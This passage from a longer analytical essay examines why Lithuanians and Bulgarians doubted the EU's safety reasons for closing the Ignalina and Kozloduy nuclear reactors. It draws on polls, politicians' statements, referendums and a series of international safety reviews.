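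Those plans failed because the economy collapsed and demand for electricity fell with it. The slump made Ignalina relatively more important, and around the turn of the century it supplied 70% to 80% of the country's electricity. Lower demand also meant Unit 2 could meet Lithuania's needs on its own, so Unit 1 was useful mainly for exports.

Unit 1 also had a physical problem. In an RBMK, the small gap between each fuel channel and the surrounding graphite narrows with age, and measurements in the summer of 1998 showed that the gaps in Unit 1 were closing faster than expected. Elliott and Cook think this was a main reason why the EU insisted on closing that unit early, and presumably why Lithuania agreed, since new channels were expensive. The gaps in Unit 2 seemed to be closing more slowly, which helps explain why the government agreed to close Unit 1 in 1999 but argued over Unit 2 for another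 three years.

Lithuanians also took some pride in the plant. No other country got so large a share of its electricity from nuclear power. Lithuanian scientists had taken over from Russian managers and introduced what they considered a better safety regime and more open management, and they felt cheated by the closure plan. Ignalina was an odd national symbol, though, since Russians and other Russian speakers made up 92% of the population of Visaginas, the plant's town. Ignalina's long-serving director, Viktoras Ševaldinas, was an ethnic Russian who declared in Russian that he was a "Lithuanian patriot", according to the Financial Times' *Lithuania frets as Brussels prepares to sap power* (2008).

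### What the polls found

The table gives the main polls and the 2003 vote on joining the EU. Vilmorus, a Lithuanian firm, did most of the polling. The figures come from Elliott and Cook and, for 2002, from RFE/RL (2002), the American-funded broadcaster.

| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | Ignalina | 80% in favour |
| 1998 | Joining the EU | 68% in favour |
| June 2001 | How likely is a serious nuclear accident? | 58% likely, 8% very likely |
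| June 2001 | Using nuclear power to generate electricity | 48% in favour, 27% against, 25% no opinion |
| June 2001 | Where should electricity mostly come from? | 47% new sources such as sun and wind, 22% nuclear, 16% coal and hydro, 2% imports |
| June 2001 | A new nuclear plant within 10–20 km of home | 75% against, 15% in favour |
| June 2001 | Can nuclear waste be stored without harm? | 47% no, 30% yes |
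| Early 2002 | Joining the EU | 49% in favour |
| May 2003 (referendum) | Joining the EU | 91% in favour, on a 63% turnout |

The 1998 figures show that the plant was more popular than the EU, but the pollsters did not ask people to choose between the two, as politicians in Vilnius had to. If both figures are accurate, at least 48% of Lithuanians wanted both the plant and the EU.

In 2001, 66% of people thought a serious accident was likely or very likely, yet supporters of nuclear power clearly outnumbered opponents. Elliott and Cook put this down partly to fatalism left over from Soviet times. A less condescending explanation is that people believed in the danger but thought the alternatives were worse, above all greater dependence on Russian gas. Vladas Gaidys, the director of Vilmorus, told RFE/RL that people worried about both the plant's safety and the economic consequences of closing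 it. He also said that Ignalina and the EU's unexpectedly small farm subsidies were contributing to growing hostility to the EU.

Elliott and Cook treat the change from 80% in 1998 to 48% in 2001 as a fall in support. It may be, but the 1998 question was about an existing plant and the 2001 question was about nuclear power in general. Many people seem to have wanted to keep Ignalina but not to build more reactors. None of these polls included a question about why the EU wanted the plant closed, so they don't measure how many Lithuanians suspected a hidden motive. The evidence of such suspicion comes from what politicians, journalists and the plant's staff said.

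### The objections

The most careful complaint came from Andrius Kubilius, then deputy speaker of parliament, who in 1998 asked for Western experts to reconfirm the closure agreement. He accused the European Commission of keeping real nuclear safety experts out of the debate, and suggested it might be afraid they would find that the plant could run for a few more years. "We want to play with an open hand," he said, as quoted in Bakaitė's *Why did Lithuania have to close down its nuclear plant?* (2024).

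Experts had already studied Ignalina closely, and both sides could find support in the results. Wegmarshaus cites the Lithuanian Energy Institute's summary of studies done in 1992–1997 with foreign specialists. The studies found no problem that required an immediate shutdown and estimated that the modified plant's risk was comparable to that of Western reactors. Ševaldinas still relied on this finding when he told Lapėnienė (2021), in *Former chief of Lithuania's nuclear plant*, that a meltdown was no more likely at Ignalina than at a Western plant. But the chance of a meltdown is only part of the danger, and Ignalina lacked the full containment that most Western plants have. The international panel that reported in February 1997 had also found serious weaknesses in how the plant's managers and the regulator handled safety.

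Kubilius had a better case on procedure. The EU had no binding safety standards, so it is hard to see what result of a new review would have obliged the Commission to change its position.

Julius Veselka, a member of parliament, was much blunter. He and other politicians from the People's Union "For a Just Lithuania" party suggested that Western Europeans close their own nuclear plants instead. At a protest rally in 2000, he used a poster to accuse the EU of trying to destroy Lithuanian agriculture and industry. Instead of loans for closing Ignalina, he wanted loans for power lines to the West, so that Lithuania could sell its surplus electricity there. Some Lithuanian media claimed that the EU was simply afraid of competition from cheap Ignalina power.

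The EU was helping other candidate countries keep their later VVERs running, so it was not campaigning against nuclear power as such. Veselka's demand would have been a good answer to such a campaign, but to show a double standard he needed to point to a Western reactor with comparable faults that the EU was willing to leave running.

Valdas Adamkus, Lithuania's president and a former administrator at the US Environmental Protection Agency, was the most prominent objector. By early 2002 the EU was warning that Lithuania's membership talks might stall unless it accepted a 2009 closing date for Unit 2. Some Lithuanian politicians had tried to move the date to 2017. At a press conference in February, Adamkus said Lithuania should not yield to "unilateral pressure" from the EU or commit itself to any dates. He called nuclear power a clean energy of the future and said Lithuania should have the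 same opportunity to use it as other countries.

This was at least partly bargaining. Elliott and Cook point out that a presidential election was approaching, and within weeks Adamkus told an audience in Britain that Lithuania was ready to move towards closure if the EU gave it more financial support. His spokeswoman told RFE/RL that the country would keep its promises but could not bear the cost alone.

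Bargaining is a weaker explanation for what he said in December 2008, because the treaty had fixed the closure date long before. He told the Financial Times, "We don't understand the real reason why the EU insisted," and described Ignalina as very safe in operation. He thought it unfair that Lithuania had to close something that was "not broken" while Finland was building new reactors. The comparison with Finland shows that the EU did not object to nuclear power in general, but it has little bearing on the safety of an RBMK, because Finland was not building one.

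Staff at the plant told the newspaper that Unit 2 could run for another 20 years if it had the right maintenance in 2012. Mikhail Demchenko, deputy head of Lithuania's nuclear inspectorate, called the reactor "100 times safer" than Chernobyl, which was an unusual claim for a regulator and one that nobody could check. By then the plant had about 3,000 workers, many of whom did not speak fluent Lithuanian, and up to 2,000 of them were going to lose their jobs as the country slid into recession.

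None of these critics produced a document or a witness showing that the EU had another motive. They inferred one from what did not make sense to them, such as the missing expert review, the reactors still running elsewhere and the EU's refusal to reconsider after Lithuania had spent years on improvements. These were fair reasons to ask questions, but the same things would be expected if the EU had made up its mind about the RBMK soon after Chernobyl and did not want to reopen the argument with each new set of repairs.

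### Those who wanted closure or accepted the bargain

The Lithuanian Green Movement opposed any delay. In 2002 it called for the government to register its commitment to closure officially and asked for enough money to dismantle the plant properly and help people find other work. Opponents of delay worried about reactor safety and waste storage and, after September 2001, about terrorism. The Greens hoped that a well-run closure at Ignalina would be an example for the region.

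Lithuania's chief negotiator, Petras Auštrevičius, treated closure mainly as a question of money. He estimated in 2002 that it would cost another €3 billion, and he refused to make commitments that the EU did not match. But he did not publicly question the safety argument. He told RFE/RL that closing Ignalina was a matter of "safety and nothing more" and did not mean that Lithuania was rejecting nuclear energy.

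Auštrevičius has since described the agreement as a success. He told Bakaitė in 2024 that Lithuania had accepted an earlier closure in return for more money, especially for the workers, and that it had saved almost nothing of its own for decommissioning. He also recalled strong feelings about the plant in countries such as Austria and Denmark, where newspapers kept comparing it to Chernobyl and people remembered the panic of 1986. His testimony about motives is useful because he negotiated with the EU and had good reason to notice a commercial interest, but it is not conclusive. He had his own deal to defend, and sincere public fear in Austria would not have stopped a company or a government elsewhere from hoping to profit.

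In April 2003 Lithuania signed the EU accession treaty, which included the closing dates. Voters approved membership by ten to one the following month. The result shows that resentment over Ignalina was not strong enough to turn most voters against the EU, but not that they agreed with closing the plant, since they were voting on membership as a whole.

### The closures and the attempt to reopen the date

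Unit 1 closed on 31 December 2004. Technicians began lowering its output at nine in the morning and stopped the reactor at nine that evening. A spokeswoman quoted by Bellona (2005), a Norwegian environmental group, said the shutdown was like any stop for maintenance, except that "we won't be restarting it".

The loss of Unit 2 was more serious, and Lithuania tried to delay it as the closing date approached. The country planned to build a new nuclear plant with Estonia, Latvia and Poland, but not before 2015, and it would depend heavily on Russian energy in the meantime. Russia had recently had gas disputes with Ukraine and Belarus. In early 2008 the Lithuanian government put a former prime minister, Aleksandras Abišala, in charge of talks with the Commission on energy security. He toured European capitals to try to reopen the question of the closing date, without success.

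He was probably too late anyway, because only a treaty amendment could change the date. As Van Elsuwege points out, EU governments had just negotiated a general revision of their treaties, the Lisbon Treaty, signed in December 2007. Those talks were the only realistic chance to raise the matter before 2009, and Lithuania arguably missed it. The Commission had already said in 2006 that the commitment was no longer open for discussion. Arvydas Sekmokas, the energy minister when Unit 2 closed, later said Lithuania also complied because it would otherwise have had to repay the decommissioning aid it had already received, which it could scarcely afford.

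On 12 October 2008 Lithuanians voted on whether to keep Ignalina running "for a technically safe period", ending at the latest when a new nuclear plant was finished. Of those who voted, 89% said yes, or 91% excluding spoiled and blank ballots. But the referendum failed because the law required half of all registered voters to take part, and turnout was 48.4%, about 42,000 voters too few.

Digges (2008), writing for Bellona, called the outcome an environmental victory and argued that under Lithuanian law the low turnout amounted to a majority against the plant. A Russian activist he quoted said that the Lithuanians themselves had upheld the EU's demand. This reading is unconvincing, because Lithuania held a parliamentary election on the same day and turnout for that was almost exactly the same, at 48.6%. Hardly anyone went to the polling station and declined to vote on Ignalina, so the low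 turnout is weak evidence of what non-voters thought of the plant.

Support was strong, with 43% of the registered electorate voting yes, though fewer people voted to keep Ignalina than had voted to join the EU five years earlier. A valid result would not have changed the treaty, but it would have put the government in open conflict with the Commission, as Wegmarshaus notes. It would also have given the government a popular mandate that it had no legal way to carry out.

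Kubilius, who had asked for the expert review in 1998, became prime minister after that election. His government shut down Unit 2 about an hour before midnight on 31 December 2009. Ševaldinas, who had run the plant since Soviet times, said only "A pity", according to LRT, Lithuania's public broadcaster.

In October 2012 Lithuanians voted in an advisory referendum on the government's plan for a new reactor, and 65% opposed it. According to Wegmarshaus, voters worried more about the cost than about the environment. The vote fits the polls of 2001, when many people supported nuclear power but few wanted a new plant near them. The plant Lithuanians had wanted to keep in 2008 already existed, and someone else had paid to build it.

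### How Lithuanians judge the decision now

The politicians who carried out the closure still defend it. Sekmokas told Bakaitė in 2024 that there had been no alternative and that it had gone remarkably smoothly. The government had feared Russian interference and strengthened the plant's management to guard against it, but saw no sign of any. Sekmokas thought Russia had little reason to interfere, since Lithuania was losing a large source of electricity. On this view, the closure served Russia's interests more than those of the EU countries that had demanded it.

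Dainius Genys, a sociologist at Vytautas Magnus University in Kaunas, gives more weight to the damage. He told Bakaitė that the shutdown caused "huge rage" among people who feared for the economy, and that it pushed the country into an energy crisis and left it little choice but to buy expensive Russian gas. But he blames Lithuanian politicians for part of what followed, because each new government scrapped its predecessor's energy plans and then failed to carry out its own. As a result, a transformation that every party called urgent took more than two decades.

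Wegmarshaus calls the closure an extraordinary price for EU membership, unmatched in scale by any other country joining from eastern Europe. He also describes the plant as a Trojan horse left behind by the Soviet system, attractive on the surface and very dangerous underneath, but does not really reconcile this with the studies he cites on its safety. He himself suspects that the RBMK's ability to produce plutonium for weapons may have been a decisive and so far undiscussed reason for closing Ignalina. He presents this as a question for further research and offers no evidence that anyone raised it in the negotiations.

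Lithuania is still considering nuclear power. A government working group is studying small, factory-built modular reactors, and Visaginas is one of the possible sites. The energy minister, Žygimantas Vaičiūnas, says a decision due by 2028 will be delayed, and he calls the reactors "a fairly distant prospect". According to LRT, wind and solar power now supply a share of the country's electricity similar to or larger than the share Ignalina once supplied.

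## Why did Bulgarians think Kozloduy 3 and 4 were closed without good reason?

Experts returned to Kozloduy several times and reported that the plant had dealt with the faults they had listed, but the EU kept the closing date. Many Bulgarians concluded that safety could not be the real reason. Critics in Lithuania, by contrast, complained that the EU would not let experts reconsider Ignalina. The Bulgarian case for keeping Units 3 and 4 open was probably the strongest made against any of the closures, although Western governments had good reason to be alarmed when they first saw the plant.

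### The first inspections

An IAEA team that visited Units 1–4 in November 1990 found many specific faults and a general lack of safety culture, the habit of putting safety first at every level of an organisation. In June 1991 a second team found poor work practices, weak protection against radiation, incomplete operating procedures and no structured training for operators, and the agency told Bulgaria that it was imprudent to keep running the reactors. According to Van Oudenaren, conditions had got worse that spring, after Russian technicians left in a dispute over pay. The government somewhat reluctantly shut Units 1 and 2 for repairs and restarted them in late 1992, after inspections by a Bulgarian commission and a group of foreign regulators.

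Foreign governments were badly frightened of Kozloduy. As Yugoslavia slid towards war in the early 1990s, the German foreign ministry asked its ambassadors in south-eastern Europe to name the greatest potential danger in the Balkans, and one gave the one-word answer "Kozloduy". The historian Richard Crampton tells this story in his foreword to Tejada's *Bulgaria's Democratic Consolidation and the Kozloduy Nuclear Power Plant* (2005), a study that draws on interviews and largely unpublished Bulgarian documents.

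Many of the problems that alarmed the inspectors were in training, maintenance and management, which Bulgaria could change without rebuilding anything. The French utility Electricité de France paired one of its plants with Kozloduy, and Germany sent free spare parts from the closed reactors at Greifswald. The findings of 1990–91 therefore strongly support the original demand, but they are poor evidence of how safe the plant was ten years later.

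### The restart of Unit 1

By 1995 the main worry was the steel vessel of Unit 1, the oldest reactor. French safety experts had found that vessels of this age contained four times as much phosphorus as France would accept, according to Greenpeace International's *Kozzloduy* (1995). Phosphorus makes steel become brittle faster under neutron radiation, and the vessel wall in a VVER-440/230 is unusually close to the fuel, so more neutrons hit it. Bulgaria considered the vessel thoroughly tested, but the French and German safety institutes still wanted samples of the steel.

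Bulgaria restarted the reactor on 4 October, the day the experts' meeting in Sofia ended, despite the joint protest from the G7 ambassadors. The European Parliament voted unanimously for an immediate shutdown. Environment ministers came under pressure to boycott a European conference planned for Sofia. In November European Voice (1995), a Brussels weekly, reported that the EU had frozen that year's 7 million ecu of nuclear aid to Bulgaria because the two sides could not agree on a programme.

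A compromise with the European Commission ended the dispute. Bulgaria would stop Unit 1 in May 1996 and let contractors cut samples from the reactor vessel. The Commission would pay about ECU 10.9 million for the tests and for fuel to run other power stations in the meantime. Both sides largely kept to the agreement, and the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow tested the samples that autumn. The steel was in better condition than many experts had predicted, and the vessel could withstand the sudden cooling that they feared might split it. The French and German institutes conceded that the results were better than they had expected, but they still considered the reactor deficient in several other ways and wanted more tests and major upgrades before it ran beyond 1998. Unit 1 returned to the grid in January 1997.

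Bulgarians could fairly say that the fear behind the G7 protest had turned out to be exaggerated. But the good test result does not justify restarting the reactor in October 1995, because Bulgaria ran it for seven months before anyone knew the result. The institutes' reaction to the tests also fed distrust. People in Sofia could think the West had lost one argument and moved on to the next, while the institutes had seen the vessel as only the most urgent of many concerns.

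### What the plant changed at Units 3 and 4

Kozloduy's managers spent heavily on repairs for the rest of the decade. The Bulgarian Nuclear Society, a professional association that opposed closure, lists $145 million for Units 1–4 in 1991–1996 and another $100 million in 1997–1999. After the government agreed in 1999 to close Units 1 and 2, the work concentrated on Units 3 and 4, which received another $66 million in 2000–2002. The Republic of Bulgaria (2001) reported to the other members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety that the plant was paying 90% of the cost of rebuilding those two units itself.

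Units 3 and 4 entered service in 1980 and 1982, several years after Units 1 and 2, and each was built with three sets of safety equipment, any one of which was sufficient on its own. The EU classified them as VVER-440/230s, but ENCONET, a West European consultancy that studied them in 2002, thought they had always been more like the later VVER-440/213. The Republic of Bulgaria's *National Report on Fulfillment of the Obligations* (2004) reproduces ENCONET's conclusions.

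Some of the upgrades dealt with the faults of 1991. The plant put an extra emergency water supply for the steam generators in its own earthquake-resistant building, so that a fire in the turbine hall could not disable it along with the main pumps. It also strengthened other buildings against earthquakes, replaced fire detectors and fitted French-made valves to protect the reactor vessel against pressurized thermal shock. Operators received a simulator and new emergency instructions, which let them respond to instrument readings without first having to identify the accident correctly, as the old instructions had required.

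Two other changes concerned an accident that the original designers had ignored, a break in one of the 500-millimetre pipes that carry cooling water. The first relied on a principle called leak before break. A pipe made of tough steel should leak for some time before it breaks, so operators who can reliably detect a small leak can shut the reactor down before the pipe fails. The plant strengthened the pipes' supports and installed three independent leak detection systems.

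The second change was a jet vortex condenser, which the plant added to the sealed compartments around each reactor's cooling circuit. If a pipe breaks, water escaping from the circuit flashes into steam and raises the pressure in these compartments. The condenser turns the steam back into water, which keeps the pressure below what the walls can withstand. A Russian institute designed it, and British Energy and the Spanish firm Empresarios Agrupados checked the design. The condenser and better sealing made the compartments much better at holding in radioactive material, but they were still what engineers call a "confinement", which falls short of the containment of a modern Western plant.

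Bulgaria also tried to take the reactors out of the category that the EU wanted closed. In 2001 it wrote that a clear distinction between the rebuilt units and the VVER-440/230 "could justify further operation". The Russian organisations behind the original design then signed a certificate declaring Units 3 and 4 a new model, the V-209M. ENCONET's comparison with working VVER-440/213s, which the EU was willing to leave running, was a better argument than the new name, which proves nothing about safety. Of 140 measures to correct weaknesses in the original designs, ENCONET found the VVER-440/213s ahead on four, Kozloduy ahead of at least some VVER-440/213s on 12, and the reactors about equal on the rest.

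### Six reviews in four years

Outsiders examined Kozloduy 3 and 4 six times between 1999 and 2003. The first review was by WENRA, the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, whose members wanted to give the EU an independent way to judge nuclear safety in the candidate countries. Then came two IAEA missions, the ENCONET study and a visit by WANO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The last review was by the Atomic Questions Group, a working group of the Council of the EU, where the member governments meet.

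Most of the details come from Bulgaria's two reports under the convention. Those about the 2003 visits come from Kozloduy NPP's *Annual Report 2003*, where the operator had good reason to emphasize good news. The size of the two teams comes from Eurochicago, a website sympathetic to the plant.

| Review | Team | Scope | Findings | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WENRA, October 1999 | Western European regulators | Design and operation, with over 120 written questions | Concerns about the vessel, emergency cooling, confinement, fire and earthquakes, among others | Took place before the most important upgrades |
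| IAEA, October 2000 | Agency experts | Progress on 60 issues from the agency's earlier ranking | Aim achieved on 56; the full programme would bring acceptable safety | Partly a judgement on plans |
| IAEA, 24–28 June 2002 | Agency experts, at Bulgaria's request | Follow-up on design, earthquakes and operation | All 60 issues resolved | Some electrical work unfinished; less strict test for the largest pipe break |
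| ENCONET, July 2002 | Consultants, with an international check of their work | Comparison with international standards and with VVER-440/213s | Nothing that would prevent further operation | No regulatory responsibility |
| WANO, 2–13 June 2003 | 18 inspectors | Working practices | Capable staff; 23 good practices | An industry body, invited by the plant |
| EU Council, 16–19 November 2003 | 11 experts | Bulgaria's response to EU recommendations of 2001 and 2002 | All carried out; no more monitoring needed | No mandate to reconsider closure |

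According to Bulgaria's 2004 report, the IAEA considered 19 of the 60 issues fully resolved in 1994, 21 in 1996, 56 in 2000 and 60 in 2002. The plant resolved the last 39 only after 1996, when it was preparing to run its reactors well beyond the dates that Bulgaria had promised the EBRD.

WENRA raised the most searching concerns, because its members were regulators who had to make such decisions at home. ENCONET's summary lists ten of these concerns and gives the consultants' opinion of each, not WENRA's. It marks five "problem resolved" and gives the others similarly favourable remarks, such as "good protection" for fire, flood and earthquakes.

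### Whether anyone called the reactors safe

Bulgarian officials relied most on the IAEA mission of 2002. The IAEA (2002) announced that Kozloduy's safety "now corresponds to the level of improvements seen at similar vintage plants". This compares Kozloduy with plants of the same age, not with new ones, and on a strict reading it compares the improvements, not the resulting safety. In Kozloduy NPP's *Annual Report 2002*, the plant's director attributed a stronger statement to the IAEA experts, in quotation marks, that safety was comparable to that of "operating western units of the same vintage". The agency had not mentioned Western units. ENCONET had, and its conclusion is closer to the director's version.

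The IAEA simplified its own findings too. Its announcement gave the impression that the reactors could cope with "the whole spectrum" of breaks in the main cooling pipes. According to the mission's summary, which Bulgaria published in 2004, the team accepted on "conservative" assumptions that the reactors could cope with breaks in pipes up to 200 millimetres wide, but for the largest pipes, 500 millimetres wide, it accepted this only on "realistic" assumptions. A conservative calculation uses pessimistic values for uncertain quantities and assumes that some safety equipment fails, while a realistic one uses the most likely values and leaves less room for error.

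Georgi Kastchiev, who headed Bulgaria's nuclear regulator from 1997 to 2001, raised this point. He told Kuoppamäki, in *Energy Squeeze* (2006), that the experts had worded their reports very diplomatically and that the best possible safety required conservative assumptions. He agreed that the upgrades had improved the reactors in many ways, but he welcomed the closure. He compared a first-generation reactor to an old car that its owner could never fully modernise. His view deserves attention because he knew the plant and had no obvious reason to please Brussels, and anyone can check his criticism against the IAEA's text.

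The mission also counted some issues as settled before the plant had finished the work. Parts of the electrical and control systems were still due for completion later in 2002. At the end of 2003, the plant had yet to install equipment to burn off hydrogen safely or to filter gases released in a severe accident.

None of the six groups simply declared the reactors safe, but nuclear inspectors seldom do, since they compare a plant with standards and with other plants. Several groups did more than work through a checklist. The IAEA team judged that the vessels would remain sound at least until the end of their design life, about 2010 for Unit 3 and 2012 for Unit 4. It also found that the risk of fuel damage was well below the international target for existing reactors. ENCONET put that risk at about one chance in 60,000 a year, against a target of one in 10,000. According to the plant's annual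 report, even the Council's experts found a considerable safety reserve until the Bulgarian licences expired.

Bulgaria's regulator had issued those licences in 2003, for eight years at Unit 3 and ten at Unit 4. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, it had the authority to decide. Foreign reviewers had long questioned its independence, but a new law in 2002 had strengthened it, with help from the IAEA. By the end of 2003 Bulgaria therefore had a reasonable case that Units 3 and 4 were about as safe as the VVER-440/213s that the EU accepted, though not that they matched a modern Western reactor, because their confinement was still weaker.

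### A review that could not change the date

Bulgaria and the EU disagreed about what they had settled in 1999. According to Van Oudenaren, Bulgaria promised that autumn to close Units 3 and 4 by 2006. But the government wrote in its October 2001 convention report that the two sides still had to agree on the exact year, and it later argued for 2008 and 2010.

In September 2002 the cabinet made a new proposal. It would accept closure in 2006 if the Atomic Questions Group inspected the reactors and the EU took the results into account. The two sides would provisionally close the energy chapter of the membership talks, then reopen it after the inspection to review the dates. Energy Minister Milko Kovachev said that Bulgaria "would not mind fixing any date" if it got those guarantees, according to BTA. He also said that Bulgaria would not close the chapter without the inspection.

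Parliament took a harder line. In October it declared that Bulgaria would not shut the units until after it joined the EU, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported. Later that month President Georgi Parvanov wrote to the Council and the Commission to ask for the review.

The EU agreed to send inspectors but would insist on closure whatever they found, according to NS Energy, another trade publication. Bulgaria closed the chapter anyway, which removed a major obstacle to joining in 2007. By doing so, the government gave up the condition that made its formula worth having and went against parliament's declaration. The dispute reached the Supreme Administrative Court. Tejada describes the part played by the foreign minister, Solomon Passy, as a legal scandal and a recent example of how Bulgarian governments had bent the law, and sometimes broken it, over Kozloduy. The concession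 stood, and the 2006 closure date went into the accession treaty.

Bulgarian leaders went on talking as if the review might still decide the matter, although the EU had already refused to be bound by its findings. Meglena Kuneva, the minister for European integration, said that Bulgaria would not close the units in 2006 unless inspectors came in 2003, according to Nuclear Engineering International. President Parvanov promised to accept the result either way, provided the inspectors worked on "professional grounds". If they found the reactors unsafe, he said, Bulgaria would close them and bear the losses, the magazine also reported.

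The Council of the European Union's *Peer review status report* (2002) describes a review procedure that member states' ambassadors had approved in July 2001 to monitor whether candidates were carrying out the EU's safety recommendations. Nobody had asked the inspectors whether a reactor should close, so their favourable report in 2003 did not formally contradict the EU's position. But Bulgarians understandably felt cheated, because the EU had required them to improve Kozloduy 3 and 4, confirmed that they had done so and still expected them to shut both down within three years.

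In *Review of the closure dates for the Kozloduy nuclear power plant units*, a question to the European Commission, the British members of the European Parliament Chichester and Van Orden (2003) argued that the 1999 agreement rested on criteria that were already ten years old. They asked whether a good peer review result should lead to new closure dates. In a second question, *Presentation of the peer review on the Kozloduy nuclear power plant* (2003), they called for the EU to drop closure as a condition of membership altogether.

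### The Commission's answer

By 2006 the Commission was answering such questions by pointing to the treaty. Roland Kobia, responsible for nuclear policy in its energy department, told Kuoppamäki that Bulgaria had a legal obligation and that there was "nothing to debate about". OPCOM, the Romanian electricity market operator, reported that Andris Piebalgs, the energy commissioner, called the closure "a commitment from Bulgaria itself". According to Agence Europe's *Sofia wants debate about disturbances to Balkan supplies following Kozloduy reactor closure*, he also spoke of a legal obligation to close the reactors "for safety reasons". He compared reopening the issue to driving the wrong way down a one-way street.

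Bulgaria was legally bound to close the reactors. It already had all the reviews when it signed the treaty in 2005, and any one of the 25 member states could have blocked a change. States sign treaties partly to avoid arguing the same question again every year. Bulgaria had also broken its first promise to close these reactors, so the EU had particular reason to hold it to the second.

But signing the treaty did not show that the reactors were dangerous. When Piebalgs added "for safety reasons", he was relying on a technical judgement that the Commission declined to reconsider. The order of events also weakens the legal answer. In late 2002, more than two years before the treaty existed, the EU had already said that the inspectors' findings would make no difference. It could then appeal only to the understanding of 1999, which Bulgaria interpreted differently.

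The European Commission returned to the technical question in *Kozloduy Programme* (2009), a staff paper supporting more money for decommissioning. The paper describes first-generation reactors such as Kozloduy's four as "a major safety risk", mainly because their confinement is limited and one event could disable several safety systems at once. It adds that fitting a containment comparable to those of modern Western reactors did not seem economically feasible.

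The point about containment is sound, and none of the reviews had refuted it. The second reason is much weaker for Units 3 and 4. The IAEA had found in 2002 that the plant was now well protected against fires, floods and similar events, and the Commission's staff did not explain why they disagreed. They described all four reactors together, as if the upgrades to the newer pair had made no difference. They list no safety review among their technical sources, only decommissioning plans and a study of economic, social and environmental effects.

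The two sides also compared Kozloduy with different reactors. The Commission used modern Western ones, while the IAEA and ENCONET used plants of the same age. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a government that uses the stricter one should apply it to old reactors everywhere. ENCONET quoted the Atomic Questions Group's own principle that candidates should not have to meet higher safety requirements than existing members.

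Even so, the EU had a reason for refusing that was unrelated to safety or commerce. If Bulgaria had been able to escape the deal by upgrading its reactors, Lithuania and Slovakia would have asked for the same. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament made this argument openly in *Nuclear power in Bulgaria* (2006), calling the refusal a very important sign to those two countries and writing that big upgrades were "no ticket to life time extension per se".

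This rule keeps owners from avoiding a promised closure by spending money on the reactor, but it also discourages repairs. Once Bulgaria agreed to close Units 1 and 2, it limited further work on them to measures already under way or required for a safe shutdown. The plant put its effort into Units 3 and 4, which it still hoped to keep.

### Public opinion and the European Parliament

In a 2005 survey by the polling company Alpha Research, 75.4% of Bulgarians opposed closing Units 3 and 4, according to DefenceTalk's report on the shutdown. Kuoppamäki also found three-quarters opposed in recent surveys at the end of 2006. As with the Lithuanian polls, these figures do not show how many people suspected a hidden motive. People who believed the EU was sincere could still object to losing cheap electricity and valuable exports.

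The timing of the public debate probably mattered. Tejada found that Bulgarian newspapers covered the plant only sporadically and superficially in the 1990s, when its accidents were poorly and sometimes untruthfully reported, and took up the subject seriously only in 2001. The plant's most dangerous years had passed by then, so many Bulgarians would have heard little about them and a great deal about the foreign experts who praised the plant.

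In WISE's *European Parliament Dismisses Call for "Flexibility"* (2006), the anti-nuclear campaigner Jan Haverkamp complained that Bulgarian media celebrated every pro-nuclear visitor and hardly mentioned the Greens. He also called the inspections relatively superficial and said they had judged the reactors only as they were at the time. The second criticism is not quite fair, since the IAEA had also looked at how long the reactor vessels would last. But some supporters of the plant claimed far more than the inspectors had. On the day of the shutdown, Mityo Hristozov, a director at the national electricity company, said that every child in Bulgaria knew the reactors were safe. He also claimed that they were safer than 80% of France's reactors, which none of the reviews supported.

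Geoffrey Van Orden, one of the two British members who had questioned the Commission in 2003, was the European Parliament's rapporteur on Bulgaria, in charge of drafting its reports on the country. He kept trying to delay the reactors' closure. One amendment, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Europe approves Bulgarian accession report*, asked EU leaders to "flexibly reconsider" the closure dates until Bulgaria had new nuclear plants running. In November 2006 the foreign affairs committee accepted a call for flexibility, but on 30 November the full parliament rejected it by 269 votes to 264.

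The narrow vote shows that people outside Bulgaria also had doubts about the closure. The pressure to close the reactors came from Greece as well as Brussels. That year two Greek members complained to the Commission about reports of moves to keep the reactors running (Varvitsiotis and Trakatellis, 2006, *Nuclear safety and closure of units 3 and 4 at Kozloduy*). Greece borders Bulgaria and would have been exposed to an accident, but it also bought Kozloduy's electricity.

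Both reactors were off the grid by 9:49 p.m. on 31 December 2006, about two hours before Bulgaria joined the EU. The plant's acting director told Kuoppamäki that it felt like a funeral. When Van Orden left the European Parliament in 2020, he still called the decision "extremely wrong" in Bulgarian National Radio's *Jeoffrey Van Orden*, and saw no reason why the reactors could not have run for another 20 or 30 years. That is far longer than their 2003 licences allowed.

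### The call to restart the reactors

In January 2009 a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Bulgaria's gas and cost its industry more than $130 million, according to Bellona (2009). Parvanov called for restarting the old reactors. At the end of the month parliament voted to press the government to seek a restart of Units 3 and 4, in cooperation with Brussels.

Restarting Units 3 and 4 was still physically possible, though they never ran again. Workers had removed the fuel from both reactors but had not dismantled anything they could not put back. In a 2009 paper, the Commission acknowledged that Bulgaria could ask to restart the units under Article 36 of its accession terms, which covered exceptional economic circumstances. Restarting them without permission would breach the treaty. Lithuania did not have this option, because the energy safeguard in its treaty expressly did not affect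 the closing dates. But the right to ask was of little use to Bulgaria, because the Commission regarded the reactors as a major risk and, in the same paper, listed preventing their reopening among the benefits of further aid.

The 2009 appeal also differed from the earlier ones because Parvanov and the parliament were arguing from an energy emergency and had no new evidence about safety. An emergency can justify accepting more risk for a time, but it does not affect whether the EU had been right about the risk.

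### Bad faith in Sofia, unfairness in Brussels

Tejada, writing before Units 3 and 4 closed, blamed both sides. He accused successive Bulgarian governments of bad faith towards both their own people and foreign partners. They tried to get out of international commitments and sometimes argued that a previous government's promises did not bind them. He thought they had put short-term domestic advantage ahead of the country's interests and had taken far too long to create an independent regulator. In his view, only a clear EU ultimatum in 1999 forced the political elite to deal honestly with the issue.

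Although he had little patience for the Bulgarian side, he also called the EU "an undemocratic and unfair partner" over Kozloduy, and some of its policies insufficient or incorrect. His book is mainly about the health of Bulgarian democracy, so it is more useful on how the two sides behaved than on whether the reactors were safe.

Bulgaria had taken money in 1993 in return for closing dates and then ignored them, so by 2002 the EU had reason to see a request for one more inspection as another way to delay, and it did not want to reopen the question. But the plant had also changed more in those years than the EU had thought possible at a reasonable cost, and Bulgaria's record did not show whether the rebuilt reactors were still too dangerous to run.

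## Were the same reactor types treated alike in other countries?

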